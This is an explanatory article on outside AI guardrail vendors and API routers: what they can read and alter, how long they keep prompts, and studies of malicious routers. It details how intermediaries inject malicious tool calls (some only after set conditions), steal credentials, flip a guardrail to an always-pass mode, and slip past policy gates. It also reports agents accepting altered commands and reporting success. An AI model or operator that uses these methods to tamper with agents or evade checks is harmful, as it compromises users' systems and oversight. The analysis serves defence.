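# Outside AI guardrail vendors: the trust they require and the attack surface they add

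## How an outside guardrail service works and whom it makes you trust

An AI guardrail is software that checks the text going into and out of an AI model against a policy and allows, edits or blocks it. A hospital might use one to keep a chatbot from repeating one patient's records to another. Policies usually cover harmful content, leaks of personal data, and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a message or document so that the model follows them instead of its owner's. If the model works as an agent, the guardrail may also check its tool calls, which are instructions to run a command or use a service.

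Some organisations build their own guardrails, while others buy them from a guardrail vendor, an outside company that supplies them as a hosted service or as software. A guardrail has to read text to check it, so a hosted one gives another company access to the customer's prompts and responses. The guardrail's position in the path of a request mostly determines how much that company can read, what it can alter and which keys it holds.

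### The path of one request

When a patient types a question into a hospital chatbot with no guardrail, the browser encrypts it with TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol behind "https" addresses) and sends it to the hospital's application. TLS protects text only between the two ends of a single connection. The text becomes readable again at the receiving end, a point called TLS termination. The application reads the question, adds its system prompt (the standing instructions for the model) and perhaps part of the patient's record, and sends it all over a second TLS connection to the model provider, the company that runs the model. That connection ends on the provider's servers, which need readable text to produce an answer. The answer returns over the same two connections.

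Now add an inline gateway, a service through which all traffic to and from the model passes. Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for other companies' sites, sells one. Liao, in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, describes how it handles a request. With the TLS connections filled in, the hops are these:

1. The patient's browser connects to the application. TLS ends there, and the hospital holds readable text.
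2. The application connects to the gateway in place of the model provider. TLS ends at the gateway, and Cloudflare now holds readable text as well.
3. The gateway runs the prompt through a guard model, a machine-learning model trained to classify text as allowed or not allowed. In Liao's account this is Llama Guard 3 8B, which Meta made and which Cloudflare runs on its own servers. Depending on the customer's settings, the gateway blocks a bad prompt, or flags it and lets it through.
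4. If the prompt may proceed, the gateway opens a new TLS connection to the model provider. TLS ends at the provider, which holds readable text.
5. The response returns to the gateway, which decrypts it, checks it, logs the result and passes it on to the application and so to the patient.

In Liao's example, a user asks an OpenAI model how to steal company data undetected. Llama Guard classifies the prompt under non-violent crimes, the gateway returns "Prompt blocked due to security configurations", and OpenAI never receives the request. Because the gateway sits between the user and OpenAI, it could also block or rewrite any other prompt sent through it.

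*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this position for API routers, which forward requests to one of several model providers. A router ends the client's TLS session and opens a separate one upstream, so it holds the whole exchange as plain text during each request. The client cannot tell whether the router has replaced the provider's answer. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes the same exposure for gateways in general, whose operators have access to prompts, tool calls, credentials and responses. Neither paper studied guardrail vendors, but the finding also applies to inline guardrails because it depends on where TLS ends, not on what kind of company runs the machine.

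In a side call, the application keeps its direct connection to the model provider, sends a copy of the text to the guardrail over a second connection, and receives only a verdict. Check Point, an Israeli-American maker of firewalls, sells a guardrail of this type, formerly called Lakera Guard. According to Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint*, the service returns a small record with a field named "flagged", set to true or false. The application then decides whether to block the exchange, warn the user or raise an alert. Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* recommends making the call after the model answers but before the user sees the answer, so that one request covers both prompt and response.

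Some customers also screen the prompt before it goes to the model, partly to keep sensitive data from the model provider. If the guardrail is hosted, the guardrail vendor has already received that data.

A side call often shows the vendor about as much as a gateway does. Check Point asks for the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any tool calls with their results, and it has customers add reference documents as extra messages. It also recommends attaching the user's ID, session ID and IP address to help trace abusers. A side call does prevent the vendor from rewriting the response, because the vendor never delivers it.

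### Four designs compared

Both designs so far assume that the customer controls the application. The customer doesn't control the public chatbots that employees use in a browser, so vendors sell a browser extension or a program for the employee's device. An extension reads the text on the page before the browser encrypts it. A device program can instead install its own certificate on the device, which lets it terminate TLS there. Either may send the text to the vendor's cloud for a verdict.

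In the remaining design, the customer runs the software. It comes as a library, which is code loaded into the application, or as a container, which is a packaged program running beside it. Check Point offers its guardrail as containers that read their policies from files, with encrypted connections between components. This self-hosted version needs no API key. The application still makes a side call, but the call stays on the customer's network.

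| Design | What it can read | What it can change | Secrets it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline gateway, hosted | Every prompt, response and tool call that passes through | All of them, in both directions | The customer's key for the model provider, in transit or stored |
| Side call, hosted | The copy the application sends, often with history and user details | The verdict, and any masking positions it returns | Its own customer's access key, plus any secrets that happen to be in the text |
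| Browser or device agent | Pages it has permission to read, or all traffic it decrypts | The same pages or traffic | Possibly login cookies and passwords; the private key behind a certificate it installed |
| Library run by the customer | Anything the application can read | Anything the application can change | Whatever keys the application has |
| Container run by the customer | The copy the application sends | The verdict, and any masking positions it returns | None required for a basic side call |

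The key in the table's top row is the customer's API key for the model provider. The provider bills each request to the account whose key comes with it, so anyone holding the key can spend the customer's money. Cloudflare's *BYOK (Store Keys)* describes two ways to supply the key, and Cloudflare handles a working key in both. The application can send the key through the gateway with every request, or the customer can store it with Cloudflare once and remove it from the application's code. Storing it leaves fewer copies in the customer's own systems and makes the key easier to replace.

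The phrase "only a verdict" understates how much a verdict can affect the application. Check Point's service has a Detect mode, meant for trial periods, in which the "flagged" field always comes back false whatever the detectors found. A customer can switch between Detect and Enforce from a web dashboard without changing the application. Anyone else who gets into the dashboard could switch the service to Detect, and the application, which checks only the "flagged" field, would treat every message as clean. The service can also return the positions of personal data in the text so that the application can mask it, and wrong positions would leave the data visible.

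A library runs in-house, so the vendor receives no text unless the software sends it back. But the vendor's code runs inside the application with the application's own permissions, and a malicious update would inherit all of them. A container is easier to isolate, because the customer can limit what it receives and block its internet access.

Where the guardrail sits and who operates it are separate choices, and vendors sell most of the combinations. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS Overview* lists an inline product, Network Intercept, and a side-call product, API Intercept. For the firewall version, the company's *AI Runtime Firewall, VM-Series, and CNGFW Deployment in Public Clouds* instructs customers to turn on TLS decryption so that the firewall can read traffic between applications and models. This firewall has the same access to the text as an inline gateway, but the customer operates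 it in their own cloud network.

### Trusted parties, attack surface and adversaries

In security engineering, a trusted party is someone whose misbehaviour or compromise would break a system's security. The term describes a dependency, whether or not the party deserves trust, and engineers try to have as few trusted parties as they can. A system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker could try to get in or interfere. Xie and colleagues use a related idea, the trusted computing base, which is the code that must be correct for a security guarantee to hold. They put the part of their router that handles readable text inside an enclave (a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter) and cut that part down to 851 lines of code.

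A hosted guardrail adds to both counts even when it works perfectly. An attacker could steal the readable text it needs, or try to corrupt the verdicts that decide what gets through. It also brings servers, a dashboard, access keys, software packages and staff that the hospital didn't have to worry about before. A guardrail is one of the modules that process a language model's input and output. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, states that a system built on a language model takes on the vulnerabilities of each of its components, including these modules.

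Guardrails may still be worth buying. If a chatbot leaks records to anyone who phrases a request cleverly, a guardrail that stops most of those leaks may remove far more risk than it adds. But a break-in at the vendor could expose every conversation the vendor has kept, whereas the chatbot leaks records one conversation at a time.

The people who might exploit the vendor's position differ in how they come by it.

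An outside intruder has to break into the vendor's systems or a customer's account with the vendor. Neither route goes through the hospital's own defences. What the intruder gains depends on what the vendor stores and whether live traffic passes through the compromised machines.

A vendor's employees may already have access to real customer text for ordinary reasons, such as tuning detectors to reduce false alarms. Check Point advises customers that about 6,000 representative data points are usually enough to calibrate its detectors, and it offers to have its machine-learning experts tune them to a customer's data if the customer consents.

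The vendor itself might also keep text longer than it promised or use it to train a product. Xie and colleagues assume a worse case, in which the operator runs any code it likes inside the router and reads and writes all the router's databases. Such operators exist among API routers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 commodity routers in which nine inserted malicious tool calls. The measurement is better evidence of what an operator in that position can do than of how often guardrail vendors do it, because a listed security company has a reputation and large contracts to lose, while a cheap reseller of model access may have neither.

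A vendor's suppliers can do harm in two ways. Some handle customers' data, such as the cloud company whose machines the vendor rents, and privacy law calls these subprocessors. Others never see any text but affect the guardrail's verdicts. For example, Meta receives nothing from Cloudflare's gateway, but Meta trained the model that determines which prompts pass.

Last, authorities such as courts, police forces and intelligence agencies can legally order a vendor to hand over what it holds, in some countries without telling the customer. TLS doesn't prevent this, because the vendor has the text in readable form. If the vendor and the hospital are in different countries, the patients' data is subject to a second legal system.

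### Counting the readers of a hospital's prompts

The figures here are illustrative and do not come from any vendor's list of subprocessors. A company is "able to read" text if the text exists in readable form on machines the company controls, whether or not anyone there looks at it.

Suppose the hospital runs its chatbot on rented cloud servers and pays a model provider to generate the answers. The provider rents servers from a different cloud company. Four organisations can read the prompts: the hospital, its cloud host, the model provider and the provider's cloud host.

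The hospital then adds a hosted guardrail by side call. The vendor and its cloud host can read the prompts. So can a company that stores and searches the vendor's logs, if those logs contain the text. The number of parties that can read the prompts rises from four to seven, although the hospital signed only one new contract.

The total can go higher. The documentation for Bifrost, an AI gateway, describes an integration in which the gateway holds a response until it is complete, sends it to Check Point for screening, and then blocks, redacts or releases it. A hospital that rented a hosted gateway and had it call another company's guardrail in this way would add the gateway company and its cloud host, bringing the total to nine.

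Shared suppliers lower the count. If the hospital, the model provider and the guardrail vendor all rent from the same cloud company, the count is three before the guardrail and five after it. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because each tenant still has its own account, passwords and configuration, and an intruder needs only one of them. If the hospital runs the guardrail itself in a container that sends nothing out, the guardrail doesn't raise the count.

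### Who sells guardrails in 2026

Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory last updated on 20 November 2026, lists 17 products, of which five are open source or have an open-source edition. Among the large cloud companies, Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft sells Prompt Shields and Google sells Model Armor. Cloudflare and Akamai, which already carry web traffic for their customers, sell guardrails that run on the same networks. The directory still lists specialists such as Lasso Security and NeuralTrust, but larger companies have bought many of the start-ups that defined the field.

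Check Point (2025) announced an agreement on 16 September 2025 to buy Lakera, which was founded in 2021 and has offices in Zurich and San Francisco. It expected to close the deal by the end of the year. A later trade report, *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation*, records the completion, and the product's documentation now carries Check Point's name. F5 (2025), which sells equipment and software for managing application traffic, announced on 29 September 2025 that it had completed its purchase of CalypsoAI, whose product became F5 AI Guardrails. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* puts the prices at about $300 million for Lakera and $180 million for CalypsoAI. It also lists Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI for $650 million and CrowdStrike's purchase of Pangea for $260 million.

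Acquisitions continued through 2026. TechIntelPro's *Proofpoint Acquires Acuvity for Agentic AI Security* (2026) reported Proofpoint's purchase in February. On 29 May, Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed its purchase of Portkey, an AI gateway maker, whose product it plans to use as the gateway for its whole AI security platform. SecurityWeek's *Fortinet Acquires AI Security Company Virtue AI* covers a similar purchase by another firewall maker.

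An acquisition like these changes whom the customer has to trust, and the customer has no say in it. The new owner may have a stronger security team than the start-up. It may also already run the customer's firewalls, in which case one company would have access to both the customer's network traffic and its prompts.

Customers who run guardrail software themselves still have to trust somebody to keep fixing it. Harvey (2026), a company that makes AI for law firms, announced on 9 September that it had bought Guardrails AI, whose open-source framework has more than 250,000 downloads a month. The Guardrails AI team would start work on Harvey's products immediately, and the announcement contains no plan for maintaining the framework. The owners of LLM Guard, another open-source toolkit in the directory, archived its code on 9 July 2026 with a notice that they no longer develop or maintain it.

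## What a service in the middle can read, change and let through

Someone who controls a guardrail can misuse it to read traffic, rewrite it, block it, let through what the policy forbids, or falsify the logs. That person might be the vendor, one of its employees or an intruder. How many of these things they can do depends on the design.

| Power | Hosted inline gateway | Hosted side call | Browser or device agent | Software the customer runs |
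|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | All traffic | The copies it receives | Pages or traffic it can open | Only what the software sends out |
| Rewrite | Yes | Only if the application uses text or masking positions from the vendor | Yes | A library can; a container only as in a side call |
| Block | Yes | Yes, if the application obeys the verdict | Yes | Yes, through faulty or malicious code |
| Wrongly allow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through faulty or malicious code |
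| Falsify logs | The record of all traffic | The vendor's own record of verdicts | The record of what the employee did | Any logs the software writes |

### The five powers

Reading is the hardest misuse to notice, because a service can copy traffic without changing it. The customer may find out only when somebody uses the copied data. An agent's traffic also holds more than a chatbot's, since it can include the contents of files and the settings where programs often keep their passwords. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) covers a case at three companies that host AI models.

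A gateway could add instructions to a prompt on its way to the model, or change an answer or a tool call on its way back.

In a side call, the vendor can't rewrite the application's text if it returns only a verdict, but some vendors also return text. CrowdStrike's *AIDR API Reference* describes a service that analyses and redacts content. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes an equivalent that checks text without calling a model and returns a masked version when the guardrail intervenes. If the application uses the returned text in place of its own, the vendor could put anything in it.

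Returning the positions of personal data is safer than returning rewritten text. API7's *Lakera Guard* documents an integration in which Lakera reports where the personal data is and API7's gateway software replaces each stretch with a placeholder. If Lakera reported the wrong positions, the gateway could hide a drug dose from a patient but couldn't change it from 5 mg to 50 mg.

A gateway vendor can block a message by not forwarding it, and a side-call vendor can do so by returning a false alarm. The false alarm has less effect if the application responds with a warning, one of the options in Lakera's *Screen content for threats*. Widespread blocking wouldn't stay hidden for long because users tend to complain about blocked messages, but selective blocking might. API7's gateway gives the user a deliberately generic error and keeps the detector's details in its own log, so the user can't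 tell a real violation from an invented one. Even the enclave router that Xie and colleagues built lets its operator make requests fail.

The most serious power that a side call gives away is the power to let attacks through. Someone who controls the verdicts can send an attack, such as instructions hidden in a document that the hospital's chatbot will read, and return "false" for the message that contains it. If they judge every other message correctly, the guardrail will appear to work. A customer-run container has the same weakness if the vendor ships a corrupted guard model, although an attacker can't send new commands to a container with no internet access.

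Harmful text can also get through without any misconduct. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, has a plugin that sends text to Lakera for screening. The plugin doesn't send the arguments of tool calls, such as the command to run, and if a reply consists only of a tool call, the plugin releases it unscanned. A customer who installed this guardrail to control an agent would leave the agent's commands unchecked.

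After an incident, the customer needs the logs to find out what the guardrail let through and what it stopped. Someone who misuses a hosted gateway may also be able to delete the evidence. The application can record what it sent and received, but not what the gateway sent on to the model provider. A side call gives the customer better records, because the application receives every verdict and can store it. Check Point's responses include an identifier for each request, so the customer can compare its record with the vendor's.

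### Why an altered response looks like the original

TLS protects only one connection at a time, so a client can't use it to tell whether a gateway changed a response. To make such changes detectable, the model provider would have to sign its responses. A digital signature is a value computed from a text with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if the text has changed.

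*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces protection of this kind between the client and the model. Stricter versions of TLS wouldn't provide it, because they only make the client more certain which gateway it has reached.

Asking the question again doesn't help much either, because language models often word their answers differently each time, so a mismatch proves little. The style may not reveal the change, because an intermediary can have the same model rewrite the surrounding text. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rewriting the Response Path* that a coding agent could receive an altered, insecure code change while the public tests still passed and the agent reported success.

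Luo and colleagues trace the problem to agents' assumption that whatever they receive came from the model. This was safe on a direct connection, where nobody else is on the path. Developers then added intermediaries and the agents kept trusting what they received, so the weakness exists even when every intermediary is honest.

Altered responses matter most for agents that execute tool calls. A person reading a chatbot's answer may notice that something is wrong, but an agent may carry out a tool call without asking anyone, with whatever permissions it has. On a developer's computer, one altered command can give an attacker control.

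### How often intermediaries misbehave

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published the measurement of 428 routers mentioned earlier. They bought access to 28 routers on two Chinese marketplaces, Taobao and Xianyu, and from shops hosted by Shopify. They collected the other 400, which were free, from public communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the full paper's procedure. The researchers opened an account with each router and sent a coding agent's traffic through it while the agent worked on programming tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no harm. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. A separate analysis agent reviewed the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a router as malicious only if it had replaced a command or a software package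 with one an attacker controlled.

They also sent canary credentials through the routers. These are working keys planted only to reveal when someone has read and used them. Some were for Amazon's cloud, and one was the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

Liu and colleagues divide the attacks into two main classes. In payload injection, the router changes a tool call on its way back to the client. In secret exfiltration, it copies credentials from the traffic without changing it. Two variants of injection are harder to catch. One replaces the software package the agent was about to install with another, and the other waits for certain conditions before injecting anything.

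| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected only under chosen conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a canary credential for Amazon's cloud | 0 | 17 |
| Drained the Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two routers in the second row are among the eight in the first. One injected nothing until it had handled 50 requests. The other acted only in sessions where the agent ran commands without asking for approval, and only on projects in two programming languages. A short test would have missed both. Other routers in the sample may have had triggers that the researchers never met, so nine is a minimum.

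The paid routers look better on stolen credentials, but the sample included only 28 of them. If paid routers misused credentials as often as the free ones did, a sample of 28 would still contain no offender about 30% of the time. The wallet's theft is evidence that somebody was looking for keys, but it doesn't show how much such thefts usually cost, because the wallet held less than $50.

A later study confirmed no injections in 3,332 responses. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays, another name for API routers, that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Ten charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged the same or more. In two rounds in October 2026, the researchers asked for code and setup instructions, screened the responses automatically for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses, and read the flagged ones themselves.

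Wu and colleagues' results don't contradict the earlier study by Liu and colleagues, in which about 2% of the sampled routers injected code. If the same share of all relays did so, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also sent only standalone requests without secrets and executed no tools, so a router that attacks only during long sessions with an unsupervised agent would have behaved normally throughout.

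The relays did depart from the customer's request in other ways. In the first round, four of them returned 30 tool calls between them to requests that had switched tools off, and one relay returned 24 of those. The official services returned none, and the relays returned none in the second round. The calls named a dummy tool that Wu and colleagues had declared but never meant to use. They couldn't tell whether a relay had altered the request or a service further along had ignored the setting.

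They also compared the relays' answers with official ones, using questions that the advertised model could answer but cheaper models tended to miss. Seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten gave noticeably different results in the first round. If price didn't matter, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Some relays may have substituted a cheaper model, but added instructions or different settings could also have changed the answers.

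Usage figures are hard to check when the intermediary reports them. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the fragments of text by which model providers bill) than the official service. On one question the official count was 36, and three relays reported about 4,400. Wu and colleagues could see the account balance at one of those three and found that the relay charged for the extra tokens. Those tokens may have been real, perhaps from long instructions that the relay added to each prompt, or the relay may have miscounted. The customer can't tell which from the bill, because the relay controls both the service and the figures.

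### How other people's traffic reached decoy servers

Customers' traffic can end up with a stranger even if the router's operator is honest. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments on how this happens.

In one experiment, researchers leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups where router operators gather. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At least one session contained several different credentials. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of resellers had picked up the key. Crosley explains that in each of these cases, whoever holds the reused key can read the traffic that uses it.

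For the other experiment, the researchers set up decoy relay servers with weak passwords or known flaws on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Some of those attempts were probably automated scanning, but other people's routers also began to send real traffic through the decoys. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and received 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions across 398 projects or machines. A malicious operator could have inserted commands into all 440 sessions. In 401 of them, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval, so the inserted commands would not have needed a clever disguise.

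The people in those sessions probably didn't know the decoys existed. A client chooses only the first router, and routers often buy access from one another. Crosley repeats the paper's example of a developer who buys from a reseller on Taobao. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter (a large commercial router), which passes them to the company that hosts the model. Each of the four can read the request and change the response, and the later ones can't tell whether an earlier one has interfered.

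### What defences on the client's side can catch

Liu and colleagues built a test router to see how agents would treat altered tool calls. They sent 1,000 requests for each type of attack through each of four agent programs: Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenCode. None of the programs checked where a tool call had come from. All of the plain injections and 99.6% of the package substitutions arrived in a form the programs would accept. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped an altered command from doing damage.

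They then tested three defences that a client can install without the provider's help, using artificial attacks generated by their own scripts.

A fail-closed policy gate stops any command that it can't match to an approved list. One such gate blocked downloads from unlisted domains and installations of unlisted packages. In tests, it stopped all 500 plain injections and all 500 package substitutions, along with 1% of harmless commands. But when the researchers simulated an attacker who knew about the gate and used sources already on the approved list, every attack got through.

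Anomaly screening scores each tool call by how unusual or risky it looks. It flagged 89% of plain injections, but only about half of package substitutions and about half of injections made only under particular conditions. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. When tuned to flag only 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost none of the package substitutions. A security team could use it to decide which calls to look at first, but it is too weak to rely on alone.

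An append-only log, which programs can add to but not delete from, records each request and response along with the router's address. It doesn't stop attacks, but investigators can use it later to work out which sessions passed through a bad router. At about 1.26 kilobytes an entry, a million entries would take up a little over a gigabyte. The log can't show whether the router changed a response before the client recorded it. None of the three defences prevents a router from stealing secrets, because the router has read the credentials before the client receives anything to inspect.

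The July 2026 study *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested the defences more broadly. The researchers recorded coding agents working on three real software problems, then replayed the sessions through their own router, which inserted one malicious tool call into each. They wrote 400 such calls by hand and tried four ways of inserting them, from replacing the whole response to regenerating it so that the malicious call fitted in naturally. With 400 calls and three problems, each configuration took 1,200 runs.

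Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls in the settings that let them work without interruption. Several stricter settings did no better. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to limit the agent to reading files, but it does this by instructing the model, and the router inserted its call after the model had answered. Other settings ask a model to review each action before the agent takes it, but those requests went through the same router.

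Users who judged the agents by their results might not have noticed anything. Claude Code's task success rate fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model behind it.

The researchers then added defences to Claude Code. A list of approved domains and packages blocked between 31% and 44% of the malicious calls, depending on how the router had inserted them. Separate reviewing models, which the agent reached without going through the router, blocked between 39% and 64%. Both defences also blocked harmless calls, which made up 30% to 44% of the calls the list blocked and 9% to 53% of those the reviewing models blocked.

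The July study's result was below 50%, while Liu and colleagues' gate stopped every attack that wasn't designed to evade it, probably because the two studies used different attacks. Liu and colleagues tested their gate on downloads and installations, which are what it checks. In the July study, 123 of the 400 malicious calls wrote or edited files, some of them to plant subtle bugs, which a list of domains and packages can't detect.

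The July figures come from three software problems, with one run for each combination of problem and malicious call. The researchers also left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions as the agent works. An attentive user might have stopped some of the attacks.

When an inline guardrail checks an agent's tool calls, an intruder who takes over the gateway can tamper with those calls on the same machine that checks them. A second check is independent only if it runs on the agent's side or reaches its reviewer over a separate connection.

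### How far the router findings apply to guardrail vendors

None of these studies tested a guardrail vendor, so their rates of misconduct should not be read as estimates for vendors. Liu and colleagues' sample left out services for large companies. Most of its routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran on two open-source templates. Wu and colleagues likewise chose relays that an individual could join with a credit card and a deposit of no more than $15. Deliberate misconduct is probably much rarer among established vendors because they have more to lose, but neither study gives a figure.

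The findings about agents and defences carry over much better, because the researchers ran the router themselves and the results don't depend on what sort of company owns it. An agent is no better at recognising an altered tool call from a reputable vendor's inline gateway than one from a free router, and an intruder who broke into the gateway could alter tool calls as easily as a dishonest operator could.

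The decoy experiment applies less directly to a gateway that uses the customer's own key and connects straight to the model provider. Long chains of resellers form because people want cheap or otherwise unavailable access to models, and this kind of gateway doesn't go through resellers. The vendor's suppliers may still be able to read the text.

Most of the results on rewriting don't apply to side calls, where the equivalent danger is a guardrail that wrongly allows an attacker's messages. A customer can send known attacks to the guardrail at irregular intervals and check that it flags them. This would reveal a guardrail that had stopped working, or one that someone had switched to Check Point's Detect mode. It wouldn't reveal one that wrongly allows only messages containing a phrase the attacker chose, because the test messages wouldn't contain that phrase. A short test would similarly have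 missed the router that waited for 50 requests.

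## Many customers' prompts in one company's hands

A guardrail vendor has to read text to check it, but it doesn't have to keep the text afterwards. An intruder who breaks into a vendor that keeps nothing can read only the messages that arrive during the intrusion. If the vendor stores messages for a year, the intruder may be able to copy a year of messages from every customer in the same database in an afternoon.

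### What a vendor keeps and why it wants to

The smallest useful record of a check contains the verdict, the time, the customer and the detector that fired. A vendor can also keep the full prompt and response, for all traffic or only for the messages it flagged. It usually holds the customer's policies too, and an inline gateway may hold the customer's key for the model provider.

Both customers and vendors have reasons to keep text. LLM Gateway, which sells a gateway, tells its customers that if they store too little, they can't work out why a model gave a bad answer or show an auditor what the model saw, but if they store too much, they create a second copy of their most sensitive data. When a customer complains about a false alarm, the vendor's engineers need the message to find out what set it off. Attackers keep inventing new phrasings, and a vendor that collects real attacks from hundreds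 of customers can train a better detector than any one of those customers could.

Policies can help an attacker, even though they look harmless next to patients' messages. Knowing what a guardrail blocks makes it easier to work out what it lets through. When Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew which sources a policy gate approved, every attack got past the gate. A list of forbidden words may also contain the name of an unreleased product or of a company the customer is about to buy.

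A customer can cancel a stolen provider key within minutes of discovering the theft. Nobody can cancel a patient's diagnosis.

### Why flagged messages are often the most sensitive

A vendor that keeps only flagged messages stores far less text, but leaking one of those messages would, on average, do more harm. Suppose a hospital's chatbot handles 10,000 messages a day, and 200 of them identify a patient. If a detector for personal data catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 180 messages that identify a patient and 98 that don't. About 65% of the flagged messages identify a patient, compared with 2% of all messages.

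Other detectors have the same effect. A self-harm detector picks out the people who wrote about suicide. A detector for secrets picks out messages with passwords, so a guardrail that stops an employee from sending a password to a model may write that password into its own log. Messages flagged by mistake can be just as private. For example, a nurse who asks what dose of morphine would be fatal is doing her job, but she would not want her question in an outside company's database.

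### What four vendors say they keep

NeuralTrust, one of the specialist vendors, keeps the traffic it evaluates. According to NeuralTrust's *data handling*, anyone who can open the activity page in a customer's workspace can read the prompt behind a finding until the retention period ends, so the company advises customers to limit access. NeuralTrust removes credentials before storing text, but it stores personal data such as names, email addresses and account numbers as the user wrote it, unless the customer has set up a rule to mask it. The company discards attached files after checking them. For customers who can't let text leave their own systems, it sells a hybrid version that keeps the evaluated traffic there.

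SafePrompt, a small vendor, does nearly the opposite. In its *Security & Trust*, the company promises never to store the text of prompts it judged safe. It keeps blocked prompts and the sender's IP address for 24 hours, for what it calls network intelligence. After that it keeps only hashes, fixed-length fingerprints of the data. Nobody can turn the hash of a long prompt back into the prompt, although someone who guesses the exact text can confirm the guess.

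Velatir sells monitoring of companies' AI use. Its *data storage and encryption* states that the company always keeps the outcome of each check, the time and the name of the AI service, but stores the content of prompts and responses only if the customer turns that on. The customer's organisation then holds the encryption keys. Superagent promises to store the least of all. Its *Your Data*, part of its older documentation, states that the company keeps no prompts, responses, files or conversation history.

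| Vendor | Prompt text kept by default | How long |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | Evaluated traffic, with credentials removed | Varies by team |
| SafePrompt | Blocked prompts only | 24 hours, then hashes |
| Velatir | None unless the customer opts in | A period the customer sets |
| Superagent | None | Not applicable |

These defaults greatly affect how much a thief could take. A vendor with 500 customers, each sending 10,000 messages a day, would receive 5 million messages daily. It would hold 150 million at any time if it kept everything for 30 days, but only 50,000 if it blocked 1% of messages and kept just those for 24 hours.

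The choice may also depend on what the customer pays. Check Point keeps logs of screening requests so that customers can investigate incidents, and it lists control over data retention as a feature of its enterprise plan.

Permission to keep text is separate from permission to train on it, and customers can easily confuse the two. On OpenRouter, an account setting excludes model hosts that train on prompts, but the remaining hosts may still store them. Among guardrail vendors, Check Point asks for consent before its experts tune detectors on a customer's data. Under Superagent's policy, the company would have no customer text to train on later. SafePrompt's network intelligence reuses prompts even if no training takes place, because the company learns about attacks in general from one customer's blocked prompts.

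A vendor's promise to delete prompts also protects customers less if the vendor trains a guard model on them first. Deleting a prompt a month later doesn't remove whatever the model learned from it.

### What zero data retention leaves uncovered

Zero data retention is a promise not to store prompts and responses after a service has processed a request. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, a December 2026 article on the news site anoni.net, defines it a little more loosely, as not routinely storing them. Under either definition, the service still has the text in readable form during processing.

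An intruder on the right machine can therefore copy text that the company never stores, so a retention setting doesn't prevent this kind of attack. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intrusion at the company, which hosts models. In November 2026 an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, to run code on one of its servers. On 8 November the intruder could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode.

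Logs are another gap, because programs often write data to them without anyone deciding that they should. NEAR AI also found two customers' API keys in logs that the intruder could access. Verda, which rents out computers for AI work, doesn't intentionally store prompts, but it keeps the raw logs of its customers' containers indefinitely, even after the customer deletes the deployment. If a guardrail vendor ran its guard model on a host with this policy, and its code printed any message that caused an error, those messages would stay on the host's disks even though both companies might sincerely believe that they retain nothing.

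The vendor's subprocessors may have different rules from the vendor. When a customer turns on zero data retention, its agreement is with the vendor alone, and the protection extends to subprocessors only if the vendor passes the instruction on and they obey it. Dwayne McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, argues that privacy flags bind only the first company in the chain. He stands to gain from this argument because his employer, GitGuardian, sells software that finds secrets before they reach a prompt, but the study he draws on supports it.

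Courts can also override a deletion schedule. The *Data retention policy* of Guide, a software company, has a typical clause under which the company keeps data beyond its standard periods when a law or lawsuit requires it. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI told customers that the order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, since it had no logs of theirs to preserve. A promise of zero retention therefore helps against a demand for old records, but it helps less against an order to start recording, if the law of the vendor's country allows one.

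### How Dragos tested the promise

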